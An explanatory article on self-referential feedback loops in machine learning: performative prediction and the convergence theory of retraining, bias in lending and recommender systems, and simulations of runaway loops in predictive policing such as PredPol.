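# Runaway optimisation loops: how AI systems that learn from their own effects amplify bias and escape accountability

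## What makes an optimisation loop self-referential

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the data that the system later receives or learns from. Banks, police forces, hospitals, employers and online platforms all run such systems. For example, a bank's model scores applicants, the bank lends to those with good scores, and their repayment records are used to train the bank's next model. The loop is self-referential because part of what the new model learns about the world is the old model's effect on it.

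Predictions that people act on often change what they predict, an effect researchers call performativity. It can make a prediction look right, as when users click on whatever a recommendation model ranks highly. It can also make a prediction wrong, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast and jam the recommended route. Both examples come from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026).

The EU's AI Act also covers feedback loops, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible.

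### One loan application

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe automated decision-making as a chain of stages. They took their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies how interconnected systems change over time. A loan application passes through the chain roughly like this:

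1. A person applies. Most people don't, so the bank already sees only a selection of the population.
2. The applicant has some real capacity to repay, usually called creditworthiness. As *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) points out, this is what the model is trying to estimate, and nobody can observe it directly.
3. The bank records features that it can observe, such as a credit score.
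4. A model turns those features into a predicted probability of repayment.
5. The bank compares the prediction with a threshold, and approves or rejects.
6. An approved borrower repays or defaults, and the bank records which.
7. The features and the outcome go into the training data, and the bank fits its next model to the enlarged set.

Optimisation means searching for the settings of a system that do best on some numerical measure, and it happens twice in this chain. The bank's engineers look for the model whose predictions miss past outcomes by the least. The bank then looks for the threshold that loses it the least money. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, give a general rule for the threshold. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the rule comes down to approving anyone whose probability of repayment is at least

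loss on a default ÷ (loss on a default + gain on a repaid loan).

A bank that loses $900 on a default and earns $100 on a repaid loan breaks even at 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%.

Both searches work on proxies, measurable quantities that people optimise in place of what they care about. The credit score is a proxy for the capacity to repay. Repayment is itself a proxy if the bank also cares whether its loans help borrowers, since someone who stops heating the house to meet the payments still counts as a success.

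### Where the loop closes

The list runs in one direction, from top to bottom, and a system that worked that way would be open-loop. It becomes closed-loop when the decision changes an earlier stage or what the bank later records.

Retraining, which means fitting a model again on newly collected data and deploying the new version, does not close the loop by itself. Pagan and colleagues note that if new records enter the dataset whatever the decision was, and the decision does not affect their content, the system only has memory. A weather service can refit its model every night on the day's rainfall and stay open-loop, because forecasts do not affect rainfall. Borrowers do respond to a bank's decisions, so retraining a lending model on their records can close the loop.

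Pagan and colleagues sort closed loops into five types by the stage that the decision alters. They checked these types against 24 recent papers on feedback loops. All five can operate in lending at once.

In a sampling loop, the decision changes who is in the next sample. For example, speech recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, so some of them give up, and the developer then collects speech mostly from native speakers. The next version suits the remaining users even better. Similarly, if a bank keeps rejecting people from one group, that group may stop applying.

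In an individual loop, a decision changes the person it is about. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a loan can pay for professional training that leads to a raise, or become a burdensome debt. Either way, the applicant who returns in three years is in a different financial position.

A feature loop changes a person's recorded features. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, whether or not their underlying capacity to repay has changed. People can also change the record deliberately, for example by opening several credit lines to raise a score. This changes only the feature, and Pagan and colleagues call this strategic variant adversarial.

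In an outcome loop, a prediction affects whether the predicted event happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, opens with the standard example. A model flags a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments help cause a default. Strictly, the loop closes only when the bank uses that default to train or test a later model.

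Finally, the model loop changes which records reach the training data. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, a problem researchers call selective labels. Auditors face the same problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, reports default rates only for borrowers who received loans.

Different types of loop need different remedies. Lending to a few applicants at random would reveal some of the outcomes that a model loop leaves unobserved. It would do nothing about an outcome loop, where the bank already has a complete record of defaults but its own interest rates helped cause them.

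### Positive, negative, good and bad

Engineers call a loop positive when it reinforces a change and negative when it counteracts one, whether the result is good or bad. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better score, which makes the next loan cheaper and easier to repay. This positive loop helps the borrower, but after a default the same loop lowers the score and makes the next loan more expensive and harder to repay. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a clear route until the route jams is a negative loop, even though the result is bad.

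Writers on algorithmic fairness do not always follow this usage. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that calls a loop "negative" because its effect is bad. In that loop, prison reduces people's access to finance, which leads to more reoffending. They also warn against equating "positive" with "runs away". Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes. In other systems it can level off, and negative feedback can oscillate. They prefer to ask what state a loop leads to and whether that state is desirable.

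A simulated platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend shows how differently loops can end up. Each user had an interest in the item between 0 and 1. A simple statistical model predicted interest from past clicks, the platform recommended the item whenever the prediction exceeded 0.5, and the simulation retrained the model after every round. In the sampling, individual and outcome runs, average interest started at 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

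| Loop | Rule in the simulation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who get no recommendation leave; newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps |
| Individual | A recommendation raises a user's interest, and its absence lowers it | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
| Feature | Records understate group 2's interest by 0.2 at the start; new clicks update them | The understatement fell to about zero |
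| Model | The model starts out uninformative and learns only from users who got the recommendation | Prediction error soon vanished for group 1, and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | A recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20%, and its absence lowers it by 20% | Predictions ended about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias. Most of the literature reports harm, so the possibility of reducing bias is easy to miss. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), for instance, describes the loop between exposure, behaviour and training data as intensifying all seven of the biases it discusses. The feature run is a counterexample to any general rule that loops intensify bias.

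The repair is fragile, though, because it worked in a simulation that assumed new clicks were accurate evidence of interest. That assumption fails if the same platform also has an outcome loop, in which recommendations themselves produce clicks. The researchers also chose the rules and starting conditions of each run to illustrate one mechanism, so the table shows that each result can happen but not how often it does.

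### Inherited, amplified or created

The simulations also help to separate biases that look identical in a single snapshot.

A model inherits bias when it reproduces a difference that was already in its starting data, which requires no loop. If a bank's past loan officers unfairly turned down one group, a model that imitates their decisions will do the same on its first day.

A loop amplifies bias when a difference between groups grows over successive rounds beyond what was in the starting data or the world. This happened in the individual run, where the groups differed in interest at the start and the recommendations widened the difference.

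A loop creates a bias when that bias was absent at the start. The sampling run began with two groups of almost equal size and ended with one at 8.9% of users. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to call even that loop positive, because it had no initial under-representation to reinforce. The outcome run began with an unbiased model and ended with one that misjudged both groups.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs a comparison with the same system, on the same population, with the loop cut. One measurement reveals a gap between groups and leaves its origin open. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, objects to fairness audits on a related ground: many of them examine a model's outputs at a single point in time, and so miss small biases that grow afterwards. (An audit, here, is an examination of a system's behaviour and records by someone able to report failures.)

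### A score in place of a person

Abstraction enters when an organisation uses a number to represent something it cannot observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between what is measured and how it is measured. One of their examples is the British benefits system, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. A claimant who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers a hiring tool that uses past salary as a proxy for employee quality.

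*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains that computer science students learn on day one to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. There are good reasons for this abstraction, but it leaves out where the inputs came from. That omission is a serious problem in a closed loop, because the system itself produced some of its inputs.

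Optimisation then makes matters worse, because the system improves its metric regardless of the consequences. In Valdrighi and colleagues' mathematical model of lending, when a lender measures its losses by the accuracy of its decisions, those losses can fall after deployment because applicants have become less able to repay. This happens because rejecting someone who would certainly have defaulted counts as a correct decision.

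### Three ways to fail

That case is an example of unintended behaviour, in which the system does well on its proxy but badly on the goal the proxy stood for. Amplified bias is a separate failure, because a recommender can fully satisfy its owner while driving one group of users off the platform.

The remaining failure is lost accountability. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. The bank's records show a correct prediction for the applicant who paid a high interest rate and then defaulted. Fybish and Susnjak warn that performativity can inflate a model's performance figures in this way, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. By the time the borrower complains, the bank may also have retrained the model and replaced the version that set the rate. Baumann observes that people can at least question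 a human decision-maker. Here, the loan officer can blame the model and the engineers can blame the data, which come partly from earlier decisions that nobody remembers making.

### Proof, simulation, laboratory, field

Claims about feedback loops rest on four grades of evidence, and writers often slide from one to another.

Hardt proves that retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions settles in the direction of the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is far stronger. This result is guaranteed only under the theorem's assumptions, and measurement is needed to tell whether a particular video platform satisfies them.

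Pagan and colleagues used simulation, which runs assumed rules on a computer. Simulation can handle systems too complicated to analyse with a theorem, but its results depend on the input values chosen.

Baumann's thesis includes a laboratory experiment, meaning a test of real models or real people under conditions that researchers control. Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner took a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer uses, retrained it on Spotify playlists, and studied how much fans could promote a song by placing it strategically. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in that data. The model and playlists were real, but no listeners received the recommendations.

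Field evidence consists of measurements from a system in real use, and it can contradict expectations. For example, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found that the lender's risk score led to relatively favourable interest rates for Black borrowers compared with white borrowers, and slightly unfavourable ones for women compared with men. Field evidence gives the most information about what happens in practice, but it usually makes causes hardest to isolate.

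Bias in a deployed system does not prove that there is a loop, either. Baumann recounts the best-known case, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly classified Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. That finding is serious, but it covers only one period, and the tool could have inherited the bias. To show a loop in the field, researchers have to follow a system through several rounds of decisions and new data, preferably alongside a comparable group that the system did not affect.

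## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

Economists worried about predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone retrained a model. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish an accurate economic forecast, because people would react to it and so make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast could still be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it causes, both from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast stays correct after publication.

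The argument assumes that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome, and it includes no method for finding the correct forecast. Companies rarely try to find it. They periodically retrain on recent data, and whether this process settles depends largely on how strongly the model affects the data.

### Stable models and optimal models

The modern theory starts with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, meaning fixed probabilities for every combination of features and outcome. *Performative Prediction* replaces this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's settings, θ. For example, a strict lending model and a lenient one attract different applicants and lead to different defaults, so their data have different distributions.

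This gives two ways to define a good model. Both use a loss, which is a numerical penalty for errors, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

- A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that the stable model itself produces. Retraining on those data leaves it unchanged, so it is a stable point.
- An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

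One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance. The stable forecast, which matches the true chance once announced, is about 76.7%. The optimal forecast, which minimises the average squared error, is 90%, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error from 0.179 to 0.170 because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In general, if the coin's own bias is μ (0.2 here) and the strength of the effect is ε (0.25 here), the stable forecast is μ/(1−ε) away from 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1−2ε) away.

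A model can reduce its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A video platform can learn what its users like or steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. An organisation can collect fresh data, refit the model and see whether the model changes. No such test exists for optimality, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model don't contradict it.

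### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ρ = ε × s ÷ γ is less than 1.

Here ε is the data's sensitivity to the model, meaning the most the distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's settings. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values, and s measures how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. In words, the data's sensitivity has to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

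The loss is like a valley with the best model at the bottom. Deploying a new model shifts the data a little, which shifts the valley. If the sides are steep, the lowest point hardly moves, so the next model is close to the last one and shifts the data even less. If the valley is shallow, the same shift in the data can move the lowest point a long way. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most ρ. Ten rounds therefore remove at least 99.9% of the distance at ρ = 0.5, but are only guaranteed to remove about 65% at ρ = 0.9.

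Weak sensitivity also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. But Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining fails when any one of the assumptions is dropped. The simplest example resembles a traffic forecast. If an app puts the risk of a jam at 50% or more, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it puts the risk below 50%, they all come and the road jams. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 100% and 0% forever. No forecast is stable, because drivers' response changes abruptly at 50%.

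Jumps like this are common. A doctor who treats every patient above a fixed risk creates one, and so does a bank with an approval cutoff. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Strong feedback is a problem even when the response is smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists doubt any fast method exists. So better retraining software can't be expected to fix the problem in general.

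One solution is to use a random mix of models instead of a single one. In the traffic example, an app could choose with equal probability between a forecast of 50% and one just below it. The road would then jam half the time, and no single replacement forecast would do noticeably better on the combined record. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, shows that common training methods produce such stable mixtures however the data respond. Their later paper cuts the number of models an organisation has to deploy along the way to roughly the number of adjustable settings times the logarithm of the precision wanted.

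Farina and Perdomo also proved that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. A model with a thousand settings can therefore need thousands of deployments, while they suggest that a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. The mixture also has a drawback in lending or medicine, where two identical people could get different predictions by chance.

### A signal that the model does not affect

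Hardt, who co-wrote the founding paper, took a different approach to strong feedback in July 2026. He assumed that the average outcome is the sum of two parts:

average outcome = αf* + βf.

The first part, αf*, is the stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model. For a video platform that predicts watch time, f* might be a video's quality and α the weight that quality carries. The second part is feedback. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so its prediction, f, affects the outcome, and β is the strength of that effect.

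Now retrain. For each video, the new model picks the number a that minimises

(a − average outcome)² + δa².

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is a penalty on large predictions, whose strength δ the engineers choose. Engineers usually add such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty restrains the feedback. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = average outcome ÷ (1+δ), and substituting the formula for the average outcome gives the rule that takes one model to the next:

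f(t+1) = [αf* + βf(t)] / (1+δ).

At a fixed point the old and new predictions are equal. Solving for that value gives

f = αf* / (1+δ−β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1+δ), so retraining settles when |β| is smaller than 1+δ. With αf* = 1 and a first model that predicts 0 for everything, the next four models predict:

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Next four predictions | Result |
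|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Swings, then settles at about 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | Swings ever more widely |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, 1.97 | Settles at about 3.33 |

The third row is a runaway loop in the strict sense. By the twentieth round the prediction is about 187, even though the video's own quality has stayed at 1. The fourth row also runs away, although its feedback is negative.

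Hardt's main point is that whenever positive feedback settles in this way, predictions end up proportional to the stable signal. A video with twice the quality gets twice the prediction, so the ranking is right even if the numbers are inflated. He says that even if a click depends 90% on display position and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. But with β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the error in a bad starting ranking takes 22 rounds, or almost two years for a platform that retrains monthly.

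If only the ranking matters, engineers can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right direction however strong the positive feedback is, though it takes longer when the feedback is stronger. He also extends the argument to some curved responses and to language models trained partly on generated text.

Hardt's theorem is compatible with the hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues, which holds even for simple linear responses, because the two make different assumptions. The hard cases confine the model's settings to a bounded region, while Hardt lets predictions take any value, so finding a stable point only requires solving a linear equation. His theorem doesn't cover the jumps that cutoffs cause, and it assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. Deployment can make some videos much rarer, but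 it must not remove them entirely. A bank that never lends below a certain score breaks that assumption.

### Equal groups with unequal results

So far β has been the same for everyone. Suppose two groups of video makers produce work of the same quality, with a stable signal of 1, but the platform's predictions affect the first group more. Perhaps the first group's videos appear in a feed where position matters a great deal, while the second group's viewers mostly arrive through search. If β is 0.5 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, with no penalty, predictions settle at 1/(1−0.5) = 2 for the first group and 1/(1−0.2) = 1.25 for the second.

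The groups had equal signals and the first model treated them identically, so the loop created this gap. The predictions are also correct, since the first group's videos do get a watch time of 2 and the second group's get 1.25.

Unequal feedback can even reverse a ranking. If the second group's quality rose to 1.5, its predictions would settle at 1.875, still below the first group's 2. Hardt acknowledges that when feedback differs between cases, the stable point need not preserve the direction of the signal. His reassurance about rankings therefore depends on feedback being roughly equal across the things ranked, which a platform can't assume.

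A penalty narrows the gap without closing it. With δ = 0.5, the original two groups settle at 1 and about 0.77, so the first group's advantage falls from 60% to 30%. These figures now understate both groups' actual watch times.

### Estimating feedback from successive models

An observer can also use the update rule to measure the feedback. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 from the first model listed to the second and by 0.25 from the second to the third. Dividing the second change by the first gives β, which is 0.5. If there is a penalty, β is this ratio multiplied by 1+δ. In the last row, the changes are about 0.53 and 0.43, so the ratio is 0.8 and β is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

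Once β is known, subtracting β times the first prediction from the second gives the signal, 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The stable point is then 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The method also works when the loop doesn't settle. In the runaway row, 1.44 ÷ 1.2 gives β = 1.2. Hardt notes that a company could use this method to skip further retraining and go straight to the stable point.

That shortcut is risky when β exceeds 1. In the runaway row, the formula gives a stable point of 1/(1−1.2) = −5. This is self-consistent, because a prediction of −5 would produce an average outcome of 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. But the formula also reverses the ranking, giving better videos lower numbers.

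The estimate is attractive to auditors because it needs only three successive models and the penalty used to train them, but someone must have kept those models. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), which studies how to learn the effect of predictions from data, similarly concludes that the deployed model's predictions must be recorded before anyone can foresee what a new model will do.

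The estimate fails when the environment changes as well. If β is again 0.5 but the signal rises from 1 to 1.25 just before the third model, perhaps because of a school holiday, the predictions become 1, 1.5 and 2. Both changes are now 0.5, so the estimate of β is 1, twice its true value. At β = 1 with no penalty there is no stable point, so an auditor would wrongly report a runaway loop. Random noise in small samples can distort the estimate in the same way. To separate the model's effect from the change in the signal, the auditor needs outside information about how the signal moved, or an unaffected comparison group.

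In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study retraining on data that partly responds to the model and partly drifts for other reasons. The stable point then moves, and retraining tracks it well when the drift is slow but badly when the drift is unpredictable.

The unaffected share also stabilises the loop. If it makes up a quarter of the data, the factor ρ falls by a quarter, so a loop with ρ = 1.2 drops to 0.9 and retraining can approach its stable point. Keeping some data that the model had no part in producing may therefore be a practical safeguard.

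### A settled model can still be a bad one

Convergence helps the people a model makes predictions about much less than it helps engineers, who would rather not keep retraining the model as the data change.

In the last row of the table, predictions settle at 3.33 while the average outcome is 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5. The penalty has stopped the runaway, but the model permanently underestimates the outcome by a third, and feedback has made the outcome five times as large as the signal. This may not matter for ranking videos, but it does for a default risk that determines an interest rate. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that adding enough regularisation to force convergence can destroy the meaningful stable points. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same feedback strength that governs convergence also determines whether a retrained model can have valid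 error margins.

Accurate predictions can also be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs a case in which the chance of an event closely follows the forecast but is always one percentage point nearer to 50%, apart from a jump at 50% itself. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just above it is stable and almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their squared error of 0.25 is the worst available. Forecasting either 0% or 100% would cut the error to about 0.01. If the event were a loan default, almost nobody would default under the first of these forecasts and almost everybody would under the second, but both would score equally well, so accuracy would give no reason to prefer the first.

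Repeated retraining can also settle on an unfair model. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a service whose users are 70% from one group and 30% from another. The model has to give everyone the same prediction, but the right answer is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The best compromise is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. The group with the larger error loses share, so the minority shrinks, the compromise moves closer to 1, and the minority's error grows. The process eventually settles on a prediction of 1, which has no error because no minority users remain.

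In the second example, the groups keep their sizes, but one can do more to improve its recorded features, like applicants who can afford test preparation. Retraining raises the passing mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to counter this. The model then classifies everyone in that group correctly, and about 88% of the other group. The rest are qualified people it rejects because they couldn't inflate their scores.

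Jin and colleagues show that standard ways of correcting for fairness at each round, either by penalising gaps between groups or by giving the disadvantaged group more weight, can stop retraining from converging. They also propose alternatives that keep it stable under certain conditions. Fairness and stability therefore don't always conflict, but a correction that works on fixed data may fail when the model is repeatedly retrained.

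Finally, the stable signal may be biased. In Hardt's theory, "stable" means only that the model doesn't affect the signal. If viewers skip presenters with foreign accents whatever the platform recommends, that prejudice is part of the signal, and retraining will converge on it as reliably as on quality.

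## Policing software that gathers its own evidence

Police learn about some crimes only because an officer was there to see them, so a force's crime records partly reflect where its officers have patrolled. If the force uses a model trained on those records to plan patrols, and retrains it as new records come in, the model may keep sending officers back to the same streets, whether or not those streets have the most crime.

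Most of the research on this loop concerns PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011.

### How PredPol chose where to send officers

PredPol divided a city into square boxes, 500 feet on each side, and estimated the rate of crime in every box for every shift. It used only the type, place and time of past incidents. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted the formula from models of earthquake aftershocks:

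predicted rate = μ + the sum, over past incidents in the box, of θωe^(−ωt)

Here μ is the box's background rate, t is the time since each incident, and θ is the expected number of further incidents that each incident triggers in the model. A new incident raises the prediction at once. The effect then fades at a speed that depends on ω, halving about once a week at ω = 0.1 per day. The boxes with the highest predictions went onto a map for the next shift, and officers were supposed to visit them between emergency calls.

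The formula counts every incident in the police records equally. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents from discovered ones. When residents phone the police about a burglary, it enters the records regardless of where officers are. Officers discover drug possession by stopping people, which they can do only where they are present. A model trained on both kinds of incident predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where most crime happens.

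PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the software relied on crimes reported by victims and that the company advised clients not to predict drug crimes. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, found that four of the 38 American agencies it examined did so anyway. In Elgin, Illinois, a deputy police chief told the reporters that the algorithm used data on both arrests and emergency calls.

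### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran PredPol's published formula on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drugs because public health surveys estimate drug use without relying on police data. They combined a national survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Drug arrests, however, were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

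When Lum and Isaac ran the formula for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. The simulated patrols had added nothing to the records, so there was no feedback loop yet, and the bias came from the arrests already recorded.

They then ran the simulation again with a feedback loop. Wherever the formula sent a patrol, they increased recorded crimes by 20% and fed the enlarged records back into it the next day. Compared with the first run, the formula gave increasingly high odds that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but not whether they do.

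Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland records also included reports that led to no arrest. She added that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because even if a force started with perfectly representative records, the extra crimes officers found in the targeted places would make them unrepresentative. This is true only of crimes that officers find by patrolling, because a burglary victim will usually call the police whether or not a patrol car has been past.

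### Drawing districts from an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A, and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. A police force with one officer repeats the same routine every day:

1. Draw a ball at random and patrol the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
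3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of district A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there. The researchers wanted each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates, so the right split is 50–50. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the split settles in the long run at a random value, which is as likely to be near 90–10 as near 50–50. If one district happens to be drawn more often early on, it gets more patrols, and the other has fewer chances to catch up.

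With a larger starting record, the outcome depends less on chance and more on history. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, district A starts with 62% of the patrols. Under the same theorem, its share will very probably end up between 58% and 65%, even though the districts have equal crime. The urn preserves the old imbalance without correcting or enlarging it.

Suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance in district B. The right split would give B about 52% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in their model B's share approaches 100% with certainty. At an even split, officers find 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A, so B's share of patrols rises a little. Officers then visit B more often and still find more crimes per visit there, so its share keeps rising and never settles below 100%.

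The theorem shows where the process ends up but not how long it takes, and with crime rates this close it is extremely slow. If each district starts with 100 balls and the officer makes one patrol a day, the average path takes more than 350 years to reach a 60–40 split, which is too slow to matter much in practice. The result matters more when crime rates differ by a larger amount, when officers record many incidents a day, or when the model discards old records.

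All three applied in the researchers' test on Oakland. They compared the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. The districts started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The busier district should have received 3.69 ÷ (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose to 100% in 1,000-day simulations that used only discovered incidents.

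### Adding reports from residents

Reported incidents limit the feedback loop because they come in from both districts every day, wherever the officer goes. They act like the stable signal in Hardt's theory, which is the part of the outcome that the model does not affect.

Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the split that results. If λ* is the quieter district's true share of crime, its long-run share of patrols is

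(1+κ)/2 − √[((1+κ)/2)² − κλ*].

The quantity κ compares the strength of the two sources. It is the total weight of reported incidents in both districts, divided by the weighted difference between the districts in discovered incidents. When the two sources count equally, the Oakland rates give κ = (0.5 × 6.51) ÷ (0.5 × 0.87) = 7.48. The quieter district's true share is 2.82 ÷ 6.51 = 43.3%, but the formula gives it 40.1% of patrols and the busier district 59.9%.

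This split sustains itself. Each day the busiest district adds 0.5 × 3.69 records from reports and 0.5 × 3.69 × 0.599 from discoveries, or 2.95 in total. The same calculation gives 1.98 for the other district. The busiest district's share of new records is therefore 2.95 ÷ 4.93, which is again 59.9%.

Other weights give these results for the same two districts:

| Weight on reported incidents | Busiest district's share of patrols |
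|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (the true share) |

Even a small independent signal stops the runaway loop, and giving that signal half the weight cuts the error from 43 percentage points to about 3. Some error remains because the other half of the weight goes to incidents that officers find, and they find more where they patrol more often.

The researchers also replaced the urn with PredPol's own formula, trained on the previous 180 days, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. With discovered incidents alone, the split varied widely from run to run. Even with many reported incidents added, the formula remained vulnerable to runaway feedback.

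### Throwing evidence away

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the data before they reach the model, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. The correction discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the district where it was found.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, and officers spend 90% of their time in the first. Out of 1,000 discovered incidents, about 900 will come from the first district and 100 from the second. The filter discards 90% of the 900 and 10% of the 100, which leaves 90 from each. In the simulations, the filter moved both the urn and PredPol's formula towards the right split, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

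This method discards 820 of the 1,000 records in the example. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from more frequently patrolled districts, as survey statisticians do with people who are more likely to enter a sample. But then a few incidents from a rarely patrolled district count for a great deal. Neither method can help with a district that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries from it to keep or weight.

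The filter must leave reported incidents alone, since they don't depend on patrols. A force therefore has to label every record by how it arose and know where its officers actually went, which the software's recommendations don't reliably show. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that an officer may concentrate on an area after remembering several earlier predictions for it. The software would have influenced those visits, but they wouldn't appear in its recommendations for that day.

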